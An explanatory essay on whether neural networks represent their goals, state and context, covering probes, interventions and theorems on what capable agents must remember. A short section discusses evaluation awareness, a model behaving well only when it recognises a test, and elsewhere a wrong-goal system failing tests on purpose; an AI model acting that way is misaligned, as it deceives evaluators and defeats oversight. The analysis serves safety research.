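# Whether neural networks represent their own goals, state and context

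## What it means for a network to represent a goal, a state or a context

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples or by trial and error, rather than following rules a programmer wrote. Networks play games, steer robots and, as language models, write software and carry out long tasks on computers. People describe them as they would a person, saying that a system is trying to win, has lost its place or has noticed that it is being tested. Each description could be true of something inside the network, or it could be shorthand for how the network behaves. Interpretability, the study of the insides of trained networks, offers ways to find out which. The answer matters for predicting what a system will do when its circumstances change.

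Suppose a delivery robot works in two buildings with identical corridors. To reach the mailroom, it must turn left at the end of the corridor in building A and right in building B. The camera picture at the turning point is the same in both buildings, so the robot cannot tell from the picture alone which way to turn.

The robot's given goal is the objective stated in its input, here "take this parcel to the mailroom". Its learned goal is whatever training has disposed it to pursue, regardless of the instruction. If the mailroom had the only blue door in each building, training would have rewarded heading for blue doors as much as heading for mailrooms, and the robot could have learned to do either. The state is the set of facts about the current situation that matter for the next action, including progress through the task. Examples are how far along the corridor the robot is, whether the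 parcel is on board, and whether the robot has already stopped at the front desk. The context is the kind of environment the robot is in, which here is the building. A plan is a sequence of actions worked out in advance, such as "left, then the third door".

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives most of these a symbol. The environment is $e$, the task is $g$, the state at time $t$ is $s_t$, and the observation $o_t$ may reveal only part of that state. The history $h_t$ is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and the policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$ is the rule for choosing an action from the history and task. The agent is given $g$ but has to infer $e$ from its history. In the corridor, $o_t$ is the same in A and B, so the choice between left and right must depend on something earlier in $h_t$, perhaps the lobby. Theorems on memory give the precise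 conditions under which a capable agent must remember the difference between two such histories. The learned goal has no symbol. It is a property of $\pi$ as a whole, and reward during training cannot distinguish two goals that coincide in every building the robot visited.

Robots that behave alike in A and B can behave differently in a third building, C. To adapt to C, a robot needs an internal sign that the building is neither A nor B, a way to work out the new layout from its camera images, a goal that stays the same when the layout changes, and a way to combine the layout and the goal into a route. A robot with only two stored responses will treat C as whichever of A and B has the more similar lobby, and turn accordingly. A robot with everything except the right goal will navigate competently to a blue door, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralization.

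### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A network does arithmetic in layers. The input, such as camera pixels or words, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear rule (such as replacing negative numbers with zero) and passes on a new list. Training adjusts the weights, and in most systems they then stay fixed. The lists the layers produce are called activations, and they differ with every input. The building the robot is in today can therefore show up only in the activations. A learned goal must originate in the weights, and whether it also shows up as a recognisable pattern in the activations is an open question for each network.

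Most current language models are transformers, which process text in small pieces called tokens and keep a running vector for each one, the residual stream. A layer reads this vector, computes an update and adds the update back in. The update has two parts: an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small network known as an MLP, which works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as

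$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the vector once the attention step has added its part. At any depth, then, the residual stream is the original input plus the sum of everything that earlier layers wrote. A fact written early can stay there for many layers, whether or not any later layer reads it.

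That possibility is why we need to use the word "representation" carefully. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophy, neuroscience and computer science use the word. In the loosest sense it identifies, an internal state represents any fact it statistically depends on, so a heart rate represents excitement. In the strictest sense, later processing must also use the state. Only the strictest sense helps to predict what a robot will do in building C, because information can't affect the robot's behavior unless later processing uses it.

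### World models

The idea of a world model is older than AI. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the term now refers to an internal model that predicts how an environment changes and how those changes depend on the agent's actions. A robot would have one if it stored something like a floor plan and could compute from it where a left turn leads.

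*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) finds no consensus on what a world model should predict or how to build one, and separates people who want it mainly for understanding the present from people who want it mainly for forecasting. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) sets a weaker requirement, under which a network can qualify by representing the current state of its world in a non-trivial way, even if it cannot simulate actions. Claims that a network "has a world model" may rest on this standard or a stricter one, and evidence that meets the weaker standard does not show whether the network can plan.

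When the true state is hidden, the best an agent can do is keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and update it as observations arrive. Suppose the robot initially considers A and B equally likely, and 90% of A's entrances have tiled floors, compared with 30% of B's. If the robot sees tiles, the correct probability for A becomes $0.9/(0.9+0.3)$, or 75%. Whether trained networks compute anything like this is an empirical question.

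A system can perform very well without a coherent model, but its performance can fail when conditions change. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. Its performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random, though a consistent street map would have made detours easy to find. The article describes what the network had learned as "bags of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb that need not be consistent with one another.

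### Reading activations and changing them

The standard way to look for a representation is to train a probe, a small classifier, on a network's activations. For the robot, researchers would run it through both buildings many times, record the activations at one layer as it enters the corridor, and label each recording A or B. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, $w \cdot h + b$. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$, leaving the network unchanged, until the result tends to be positive for A and negative for B. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on runs it was not trained on. A non-linear probe adds one or more hidden layers between the activations and the output, so it can detect patterns that a weighted sum cannot.

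A powerful probe may work out the answer itself from bits of evidence, in which case its success shows only that the answer can be computed from the activations. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which a sufficiently complex mapping could match even a network with random weights to any causal account the researchers chose. They recommend using the simplest probe that works and adding a control task, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If the difference is small, the probe's success may be due to its own capacity.

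Probing only observes activations, so researchers also run interventions, in which they alter the activations and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. In patching, they copy activations from one run into another. For example, they save the robot's activations from the corridor in A, overwrite the matching ones during a run in B, and see whether the robot now turns left. They can copy a whole layer or, for a finer test, only the component along the probe's direction $w$. In steering, they add a direction to the activations. Commonly, they subtract the average activation in B from the average in A to get a difference $v$, then replace $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. They can also subtract the component along $w$ and see what the network can no longer do.

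Li and colleagues use as a model case an early intervention on a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked the sentiment of the text. Holding this unit at zero made the network produce negative completions, and holding it at one made it produce positive ones. The unit controlled this one aspect of the output, but it did not determine each next character, so it was far from explaining the whole network.

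### Four tests for a representation

Together, these methods allow four tests of a candidate representation, which can pass any three and still fail the fourth. It should be readable, meaning a probe can recover it. It should be specific, meaning it tracks the thing in question rather than something correlated with it. It should be used, meaning interventions on it change behaviour as predicted. And it should be stable, meaning it holds up under new conditions.

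A representation can fail only on readability. For example, the robot's network might mark building A by giving two activations the same sign and building B by giving them opposite signs. No weighted sum of the two numbers separates these cases, so a linear probe does no better than guessing. Yet replacing both numbers with those recorded at the other building reverses the turn, whatever the destination or the time of day. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the general point that a linear probe's failure does not show that the information is missing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar result in image networks trained to count objects. Swapping the activations at the objects' positions in early layers changed the answer, although probes could not read the total count from those positions.

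Specificity is the test that corridor-like experiments most easily neglect. The robot always turns left in building A and right in building B, so an activation that a probe reads as "building A" may in fact record "next turn: left". The activation would be readable, the robot would use it, and it could persist under new lighting and new carpets, but it would represent part of a plan rather than the context. To tell these apart, researchers could pick a destination in A that lies to the right and check whether the activation tracks the building or the turn. Li and colleagues address this problem in their criteria. They call a world model "emergent" only if no simple function can recover it from the output, and "learned" only if no simple function can recover it from the raw input. The second condition is especially hard to meet for goals given in the input, because a probe that finds "mailroom"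 in the activations may have found only a copy of the instruction.

The best-documented failure is information that a network records but never uses. Li and colleagues describe a hypothetical network in which one part of a layer's activations holds a perfect model of the world, but all later computation depends on the other part. A probe would find the model, but overwriting it would not affect the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured a milder version in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using an existing probe for whether a statement is true. It used a sparse autoencoder to express the model's activations as sums of a few active features from a large set. The features that mattered most to the probe and those that mattered most to the model's answers overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting features from the overlap flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with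 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

Part of the problem is how people fit probes. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) points out that sampling noise makes even a direction the network ignores correlate slightly with the target. Ordinary least-squares fitting, which doesn't penalize large weights, can produce a probe that uses such directions and still decodes well. This happened in a toy transformer even with exhaustive data, so collecting more recordings does not reliably prevent it.

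Interventions can also give misleading results. If the robot turns correctly after researchers delete its record of the building, it may hold a second copy elsewhere. If it makes a mistake, the deletion may have damaged something else. It would be more convincing if the robot made a specific predicted error, such as turning right in building A, as it would in B, after researchers patched in B's record. Some philosophers include the capacity for error in the definition of representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a proposal by Harding that an internal state must carry information, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent. The paper argues for dropping the last condition because representation and misrepresentation do not explain success or failure by themselves. Predicted errors are useful in experiments whether or not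 the definition includes that condition.

Finally, a record can pass every test in A and B and still fail in C, or after further training. Barez and colleagues report that steering directions found on one set of inputs often do not carry over to another, and that features drift between training stages, so a finding about one version of a model may not hold for its successor. Li and colleagues allow for "local" world models, which work only in some circumstances, and suspect that these are the best available in general-purpose systems. Testing whether a record still works in new conditions matters most for the question of adaptation, because a sign that distinguishes A from B may be uninformative in a building the network has never processed.

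### Why behaviour alone does not settle the matter

Suppose the doors in building B are repainted after training, and the robot then turns left there. It may have the wrong goal, and be heading for the only blue door, which is now on the left, instead of the mailroom. It may have the wrong picture of its situation, with its network in the condition that normally goes with building A. Or it may have the right goal and the right picture but lack the skill to compute or execute the route. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that consistent failure in language models may likewise reflect limited capability rather than the absence of a goal. They add that a system with the wrong goal may behave well, or fail a test on purpose, when that serves the goal.

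Observing more of an agent's behaviour does not remove the ambiguity about its goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats an agent as a reward function $R$, which specifies what it pursues, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. For every policy $\pi$ and every $R$ there is some $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$, because $p$ can be a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Preferring simple explanations does not help either. The same behaviour fits an agent with no preferences and a fixed routine, an agent that gets a reward for exactly the actions it takes, and an agent that dislikes exactly those actions and always picks the worst one available. All three descriptions are barely longer than a description of the behaviour itself. Any sensible account also has a counterpart of similar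 complexity with the opposite reward. For example, a robot that is good at reaching the mailroom behaves the same as one that is trying to avoid it but always chooses the worst action for doing so. The theorem concerns human preferences, but its proof does not assume that the agent is human.

A modest assumption of competence would rule out the incompetent avoider. Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour can identify a goal in principle if the agent acts optimally, sees everything and generalises perfectly, and if the experimenter can design its environments. In building C, though, the agent's competence is in doubt. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that the agent has a world model that guides its actions and still find a theoretical limit on how well past behaviour predicts what it will do in new environments.

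Internal evidence can narrow the options. If the activations in B match the pattern for A, and patching in B's pattern makes the robot turn right, the fault was that the robot represented the wrong building. If it represents the building correctly and still goes left, the fault more likely lies in its goal or its skill. This diagnosis depends on reliable tests, and goals are harder to test for than representations of buildings. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) doubts that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively from either behaviour or internal evidence, and describes the search as probing for unspecified objectives. This is a real difficulty because training a probe requires labels, and a researcher who never suspects that the robot is seeking blue doors will not label runs by door colour. The objection is weaker when a researcher has a specific rival goal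 in mind and can build a test case that distinguishes the two goals.

### Why a record of context cuts both ways

A robot that can tell which building it is in can adjust its route and perhaps its speed. It could also recognise the building where inspectors test robots, and behave well only there. Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use evaluation awareness. Barez and colleagues warn that passing a safety evaluation may show only that a model has recognised the evaluation, which its outputs alone often do not reveal.

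The policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$ has the same form in the helpful case and the harmful one. It can depend on any information in the history, and the history of a test almost always contains some sign that it is a test. Erasing the network's record of context would make its behaviour in tests more representative, but the network also needs that record to find the mailroom in B. A safety researcher therefore needs to know whether the record exists and which choices depend on it, which is harder to establish. The researcher also needs to find out whether moving from a test to real use changes only how the network pursues its goal or also which goal it pursues.

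## Theorems on what a capable agent must store

A probe can show that one network records which building it is in, but a theorem can show that every agent above some level of skill must carry that information, whatever its design or training. Researchers would then know what to expect before they examine a network. If the theorem applies and the robot reliably finds the mailroom in both A and B, a probe that detects no difference between the buildings has missed information the network carries.

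Control theory showed decades ago that an agent has all the information it needs to act optimally if it keeps a correct belief state and knows what its actions lead to. This result leaves open the harder question of whether an agent could do equally well without a belief state.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that a capable agent needs a model is Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. The title suggests that anything good at controlling a system must contain a model of it.

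The proof shows much less. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), Conant and Ashby prove, under several strong assumptions, that a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, so it always takes the same action in the same state. They then interpret this policy, which maps states to actions, as the model.

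The proof does not require the entries in the table to differ. Suppose a machine has to keep a storeroom dry in all weather, and locking the door always works. "Always lock" is then a perfect regulator and would count as a model of the weather, even though it contains no information about whether it is raining. Richens and colleagues conclude that a deterministic policy is not meaningful evidence of a model. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, traces the problem to the choice of tasks. A constant policy does well whenever one response is nearly always right, so a useful theorem has to assume a range of tasks that call for different responses.

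Theorems from economics have a related weakness. Savage and others proved that an agent whose choices obey certain axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. But Richens and colleagues point out that even a policy that picks actions at random can sometimes be fitted with beliefs and a utility function, so a fit does not show that the agent has learned anything about its actual environment.

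### Recovering causes from decisions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study agents that keep performing well when their environment changes. An agent observes some variables, makes one decision, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. The decision does not affect the environment, as when a robot predicts whether a lift is working. The changes are either "local interventions" or random mixtures of them. A local intervention fixes, shifts or flips one variable by a rule that ignores all the others. Richens and Everitt also assume that no single policy is best under every distribution of the variables, which excludes cases like the storeroom. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for the changed environment.

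They prove that optimal policies for all such mixtures determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the utility. The only exceptions are finely tuned environments in which some variable never affects the expected utility.

A small example shows how decisions can reveal a probability. Suppose a lift is broken 20% of the time, and a robot earns 1 for correctly predicting whether it works. Suppose also that someone deliberately breaks the lift with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise leaves it alone. The lift is then broken with probability $\lambda + 0.2(1-\lambda)$, which passes one half at $\lambda = 0.375$. The best policy switches from predicting "working" to predicting "broken" at that point. An observer who sees the switch at 0.375 can solve for the original 20% without inspecting the lift.

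The same approach can reveal the direction of causation. If a warning light usually comes on when the lift is broken, the light could be reporting the faults or its circuit could be causing them, and the correlation alone does not show which. If someone forces the light on, a robot should ignore it in the first case but expect a fault in the second. A robot that predicts well after both kinds of tampering must behave as the true causal structure requires.

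For agents with small regret, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links can disappear from the recovered graph. Richens and Everitt tested the recovery on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden binary variables. They also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

The theorem assumes that the agent has a policy for each intervention, which amounts to being told what has changed, and that it does well across an enormous family of changes. A robot that copes with two buildings meets neither condition, so the theorem does not show that it has a causal model that would help it in a third.

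### Recovering a transition model by changing the goal

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. They assume that the environment has a finite set of states, that the agent observes the state fully, that the rules stay the same over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent's policy is deterministic and takes the history and a goal as input. Goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "eventually reach the door and push it, then see it open", and one goal can offer several sequences as alternatives. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal up to a given depth, its probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the highest achievable probability.

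From such a policy they recover the transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. Suppose a door opens with probability $p$ when the robot pushes it, and swings shut afterwards. To estimate $p$, a researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a number of attempts $N$ and a threshold $k$. Give the robot a goal it can satisfy in two ways. Either it beeps, and then the door opens at most $k$ times in $N$ pushes, or it flashes its light, and then the door opens more than $k$ times.
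2. Record the robot's first action. Beeping or flashing commits it to one of the two outcomes.
3. Repeat with $k$ running from 0 to $N$, and find the $k$ at which the robot changes from flashing to beeping.
4. Divide that $k$ by $N$ to get the estimate $\hat p$.

With $p = 0.7$ and $N = 10$, the chance of at most six openings is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%. The best policy therefore flashes up to $k = 6$ and beeps from $k = 7$, which gives the right answer. A less reliable robot may switch a little early or late, but its failure rate limits how far off it can be:

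$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N(1-\delta)}}.$$

Since $N$ attempts correspond to a goal of depth $2N+1$, an agent that is competent at longer goals must have a more accurate model. If $p = 0.9$, $N = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.03. Even at $\delta = 0.9$, when the robot has to achieve only a tenth of the best success rate, the bound is about 0.09. The bound is less informative for rare events, because a small absolute error can still be large compared with a tiny probability, so the robot's model can miss that the door jams once in ten thousand pushes.

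Richens and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal for every goal about the next state and still give no information about the size of any transition probability. An agent needs to know which action is best to choose well one step ahead, but not how likely that action is to work.

They also tried the procedure on agents that did not satisfy the theorem's premise. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, these agents failed completely at some goals no matter how long they trained. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth $n$.

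The result is less surprising given how close the goals are to direct questions about $p$. Choosing between "at most $k$" and "more than $k$" amounts to judging whether $p$ is above or below $k/N$, so $p can be worked out from an agent's choices if it judges correctly for every $k$. No agent can be good at these goals without this information, but the information could be scattered. A gigantic table listing the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem without having $p$ written anywhere in it. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

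Comparing this result with the earlier causal one also shows that an agent needs more knowledge to handle new environments than to handle new goals. If two features of the state change together, an agent can pursue any goal in a familiar environment without knowing which feature influences the other, but it needs to know once someone interferes with one of them. A robot could therefore know enough to run any errand in buildings A and B but not enough for building C.

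### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. An agent may choose at random, provided its failure rate is below one half. The limit arises because an agent that tosses a coin between beeping and flashing always achieves at least half of the best success rate, yet its choices carry no information about $p$. Below the limit, recovery works but is less precise: with $p = 0.9$, 100 attempts and $\delta = 0.2$, the error bound is about 0.06, compared with 0.03 for a deterministic agent. Cifuentes also shows that goals with two alternatives are enough for deterministic agents, so the agent must be competent at a much narrower range of goals.

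The theorem still holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even nothing useful, but this extension is weaker than it sounds because it relies on goals that refer to the true states. With no time limit, an agent can satisfy the sub-goals by wandering at random until it reaches the door and pushes it, without knowing that it has achieved the goal. Only the first action takes skill, and the right choice still depends on $p$. If the goals referred to observations instead, the result would fail in general. For example, if every state looks the same, an optimal agent doesn't need to know anything about the transitions. Cifuentes leaves open what one could recover in less extreme cases.

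Nayebi takes up that harder version by using bets about future observations. A test consists of a sequence of actions and an event, for example "turn left, take the third door, and the camera shows the mailroom sign". The agent bets on whether the event will follow those actions. If $p$ is the true probability of the event, $m = |p - \tfrac12|$ is its distance from a coin flip, and $w$ is the probability that the agent places the worse bet, then its regret as a fraction of the best success rate is

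$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

An agent with low average regret must therefore rarely bet wrongly when the odds are clear. Unlike the earlier theorems, this result assumes only good average performance, so it still applies to an agent that fails badly at a few tests.

If two histories leave the agent with the same memory, it places the same bets after both. Suppose the test above succeeds with probability 0.95 in building A and 0.05 in building B, so that $m = 0.45$ and the fraction in the formula is about 0.95. A robot with identical memories in the two buildings bets wrongly with some probability $w$ in one and $1-w$ in the other, so its average regret is about 0.47 for any $w$. A robot with lower average regret must have different memories in the two buildings. Nayebi derives from this that a low-regret agent's memory must register any change of regime that reverses a confident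 bet.

Good bets still do not determine the agent's predictions, because the best bet is the same whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the best bet is always the same although the probabilities differ. To recover the probabilities, the tests must offer the agent choices between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. In every version, what the agent must store depends on the tests, and it may ignore any difference that doesn't affect how well it does on them.

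### What an agent must remember when nobody tells it where it is

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, address the robot's situation most directly. The agent starts each episode in one of several domains, such as building A or B, without being told which. The domain determines what its actions do. The agent compresses its history into a memory $M_t = f(h_t)$ and chooses each action using only that memory and the goal. The theorem does not require a separate component for inferring context, though some agents have one.

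The robot doesn't need to tell the two buildings apart if the same action works well in both. The theorem therefore concerns pairs of domains with a shared bottleneck, a state that every sufficiently good policy reaches with probability at least $\rho$, at time $t$ in one domain and $t'$ in the other. At that state, the two domains must have no good actions in common, and each good action must beat every other action by at least $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ in long-run value. The end of the corridor is such a state, because the robot must turn left there in A and right in B.

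Let $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ be the most value the agent loses, for any goal in any domain, compared with the best policy for that domain. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. The theorem compares the distributions of the agent's memory at the bottleneck in the two domains. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for ones that never overlap. Yamin and colleagues prove that

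$$\mathrm{TV} \ge 1 - \eta - \eta', \qquad \eta = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}}{\rho\,\gamma^{t}\,\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}},$$

where $\eta'$ is the same expression with $t'$ in place of $t$.

If the robot wrongly turns right at the corridor's end in building A with probability $q$, it loses at least $q\rho\gamma^t\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$. Its total loss cannot exceed $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, so $q$ is at most $\eta$, and it must turn left with probability at least $1-\eta$. By the same reasoning, it turns left in B with probability at most $\eta'$. The goal, the view and the rule that converts memory into action are the same in both buildings, so only a difference in memory can explain the different turns. The memory distributions in A and B must therefore be at least as far apart as the two probabilities of turning left.

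Suppose the robot always reaches the end of the corridor ($\rho = 1$) at step 10 in both buildings. The discount factor is 0.9, a wrong turn incurs a loss of 1, and the robot's overall loss is at most 0.05. Since $0.9^{10}$ is about 0.35, each $\eta$ is about 0.14, and the distance is at least about 0.71. If A and B are equally likely, an ideal classifier that saw only the robot's memory at that moment would identify the building correctly at least about 86% of the time.

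The guarantee weakens for later decisions. If the turn comes at step 20, the distance need only be 0.18, and from step 22 onward the bound is zero. Discounting gives late mistakes little weight, so a robot that has forgotten the building can still count as near-optimal. This is a serious limit for agents that carry out long tasks, unless their objective gives late steps nearly full weight.

An ideal classifier is also much more powerful than the probes that researchers use. If the memory were scrambled reversibly and the rest of the network were built to unscramble it, the total variation distance would stay the same, but a linear probe might do no better than chance. Nayebi's results have the same limitation. If two agents have vanishing regret on the same tests, and their memories keep no unnecessary distinctions, then the memories must match up to a reversible recoding, but the theorem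 doesn't limit how complicated that recoding may be.

If the robot only ever goes to the mailroom, a memory of either the building or the next turn satisfies the bound. With a wider range of destinations, the memory would have to support different turns in the same building, which is closer to representing the context.

An agent can separate two domains without knowing how they work, so Yamin and colleagues prove a second theorem with a stronger premise. They introduce probe goals whose value reveals the average of some function of the next state, such as the probability that the robot will be at the mailroom door. They assume that the memory is enough to predict the value of every probe goal to within $\varepsilon_{\text{val}}$, and that the probe goals approximate the functions of interest to within $\varepsilon_{\text{span}}$. Then a decoder exists that computes, from the memory and a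 proposed action, a distribution over next states that is accurate to within $2(\varepsilon_{\text{val}} + \varepsilon_{\text{span}})$ on those functions. If the two errors are 0.02 and 0.01, the decoded probabilities are within 0.06 of the true ones. Good performance does not imply the premise about what the memory contains, so we learn less from the second theorem than from the first about what skill alone requires.

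### A test in a small gridworld

Yamin and colleagues built a gridworld called ForkWorld to fit their assumptions. A corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm, and the agent can see which arm it is supposed to reach. The "up" and "down" actions work as expected in the normal domain and are reversed in the swapped domain. The agent can find out which domain it is in only by trying one of these actions. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the correct end and loses 0.01 for each step. An agent that picks an arm at random succeeds half the time.

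The researchers trained six kinds of agent for 5,000 episodes each, with eight random seeds. One had no memory, one saw its last three steps, and two were recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from step to step. Two more received the domain as an input. The researchers then fitted a linear probe for the domain to each agent's activations at the fork. They also trained a small network to predict the next state from the activations and the action, and compared it with a baseline that always predicts the most common next state.

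| Agent | Success rate | Domain probe, later visits | Next-state error (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.28) |
| Three-step window | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 (0.47) |
| Recurrent, sees states | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 (0.46) |
| Recurrent, sees states and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 (0.48) |
| No memory, told the domain | 1.00 | not reported | 0.00 (0.50) |
| Recurrent, told the domain | 0.78 | not reported | 0.00 (0.52) |

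The agent without memory did worse than guessing. Training pulled its choice at the fork in opposite directions, and it often lingered there until time ran out. The agents with memory did much better, although with eight seeds the differences among them are too small to distinguish from noise. The recurrent network that received the domain label also reached only 0.78, so the other recurrent networks probably fell short more because they were hard to train than because they lacked information.

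On the first visit to the fork, the probe scored 0.48, which is chance, for every agent that had to work out the domain for itself. The corridor contains no clue about the domain, so these agents had nothing to remember yet. This is consistent with the theorem, because an agent can step into the wrong arm and come back while losing little reward, so the value gap at that moment is small. On later visits, the probe was nearly perfect for the agents with memory.

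That second figure may not show that the agent stores a record of the domain itself. If an agent returns to the fork only after a wrong first guess, a probe could decode the domain by combining the goal with the failed guess. Leading the agent into the same arm and back in both domains, for both goals, would separate the two explanations. Yamin and colleagues also did not patch memories from one domain into the other.

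The next-state results support the idea that memory can encode local dynamics. Prediction error fell by 63% for the recurrent network that saw only states and by 41% for the one that also saw its actions. The network with the perfect probe score did not make the better predictions, which shows that even in a world this small, telling domains apart is different from encoding how they behave.

### Environment, agent, or both together

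A researcher who finds a structured internal state must still establish what it represents. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities. A model of the environment predicts observations for any sequence of actions, including ones the agent would never take. A model of the agent predicts its actions for any sequence of observations. A joint model predicts only the actions and observations that the agent and environment will produce together. Each model has a smallest version, which treats two histories as the same state exactly when they lead to the same predictions.

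These smallest versions can differ greatly in size. In one example, the environment contains a hidden coin. The action "reset" tosses it again, "hold" leaves it as it is, and each action yields a noisy reading of the coin. Someone who holds repeatedly keeps gathering evidence and can reach infinitely many different beliefs about the coin, so a full model of the environment has infinitely many states. If the coin is connected to a simple controller that holds once or twice after each reset and then resets again, long runs of holding never occur, and the joint model of coin and controller needs only five states. A model of the coin restricted to what this controller does needs six, including one that stands for actions the controller would not take.

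If a network had learned to act as this controller, its activations might contain five distinct states, which a researcher could easily mistake for a complete model of the coin. The mistake would become apparent when a new task required ten holds in a row. Similarly, a robot's memory could be adequate for its usual routes through A and B but useless in a corridor it has never needed to enter. Richens and colleagues can recover a model of the environment only because they assume the agent is competent at goals that exercise every transition. Most experiments that look for belief states in the geometry of a network's activations have also looked for models of the environment. Baltieri and colleagues give definitions and proofs that could guide a search for the other two kinds of model, but they have not yet applied them to trained networks.

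### Predicting choices when the goal is known

The theorems so far infer what an agent knows from how capable it is. Safety researchers usually have to predict an agent's behaviour in one environment from its behaviour in another. Bellot and colleagues study how far this is possible for an observer who has a lot of information. The observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the resulting utility, and can assume that the agent correctly predicts the effect of each decision in its training environment.

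Their example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments to maximise a patient outcome. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and it is high in 40% of patients and low in the rest. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree on everything observed so far but disagree about what would happen if a second drug gave everyone high blood pressure. Under one model, treatment 1 would succeed for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. Under the other, treatment 1 would succeed for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. Watching the system in its original environment cannot show which model it has, so nobody can tell which treatment it would choose if everyone had high blood pressure.

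The difficulty comes from the 60% of patients whom nobody has observed with high blood pressure. An observer can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment does better even when the observer assumes the best about the first and the worst about the second for those patients. Bellot and colleagues prove that this test is exact, meaning that whenever it can't rule out a treatment, some internal model consistent with the data would make the agent choose that treatment. In the example, treatment 1 has a worst case of 0.4 and treatment 0 a best case of 0.8, so the observer can't exclude treatment 0. Behaviour in new conditions is easier to predict when those conditions were common in training. If 95% of patients had naturally had high blood pressure, with success rates among them of 90% and 50%, the worst case for the better treatment would be 0.855 and the best case for the other 0.525,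 so the observer could predict the agent's choice.

This is compatible with Richens and Everitt's result. They recover a causal model from an agent's responses to a huge range of interventions, whereas Bellot and colleagues observe the agent in a single environment, so they don't see the responses that would resolve the ambiguity.

The theorems also leave the agent's goal uncertain. Bellot and colleagues treat the utility as known, so their limits concern what an agent expects its actions to do, and the other theorems likewise assume competence at a stated goal. In buildings where only the mailroom has a blue door, the robot that has learned to seek blue doors makes deliveries as well as one that seeks the mailroom. Yamin and colleagues' bound therefore applies to both robots with the same numbers, and the memory of each must separate A from B just as sharply. Adding a building where the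 blue door leads elsewhere would reveal the difference as a rise in regret, but this behavioural test doesn't depend on the theorem.

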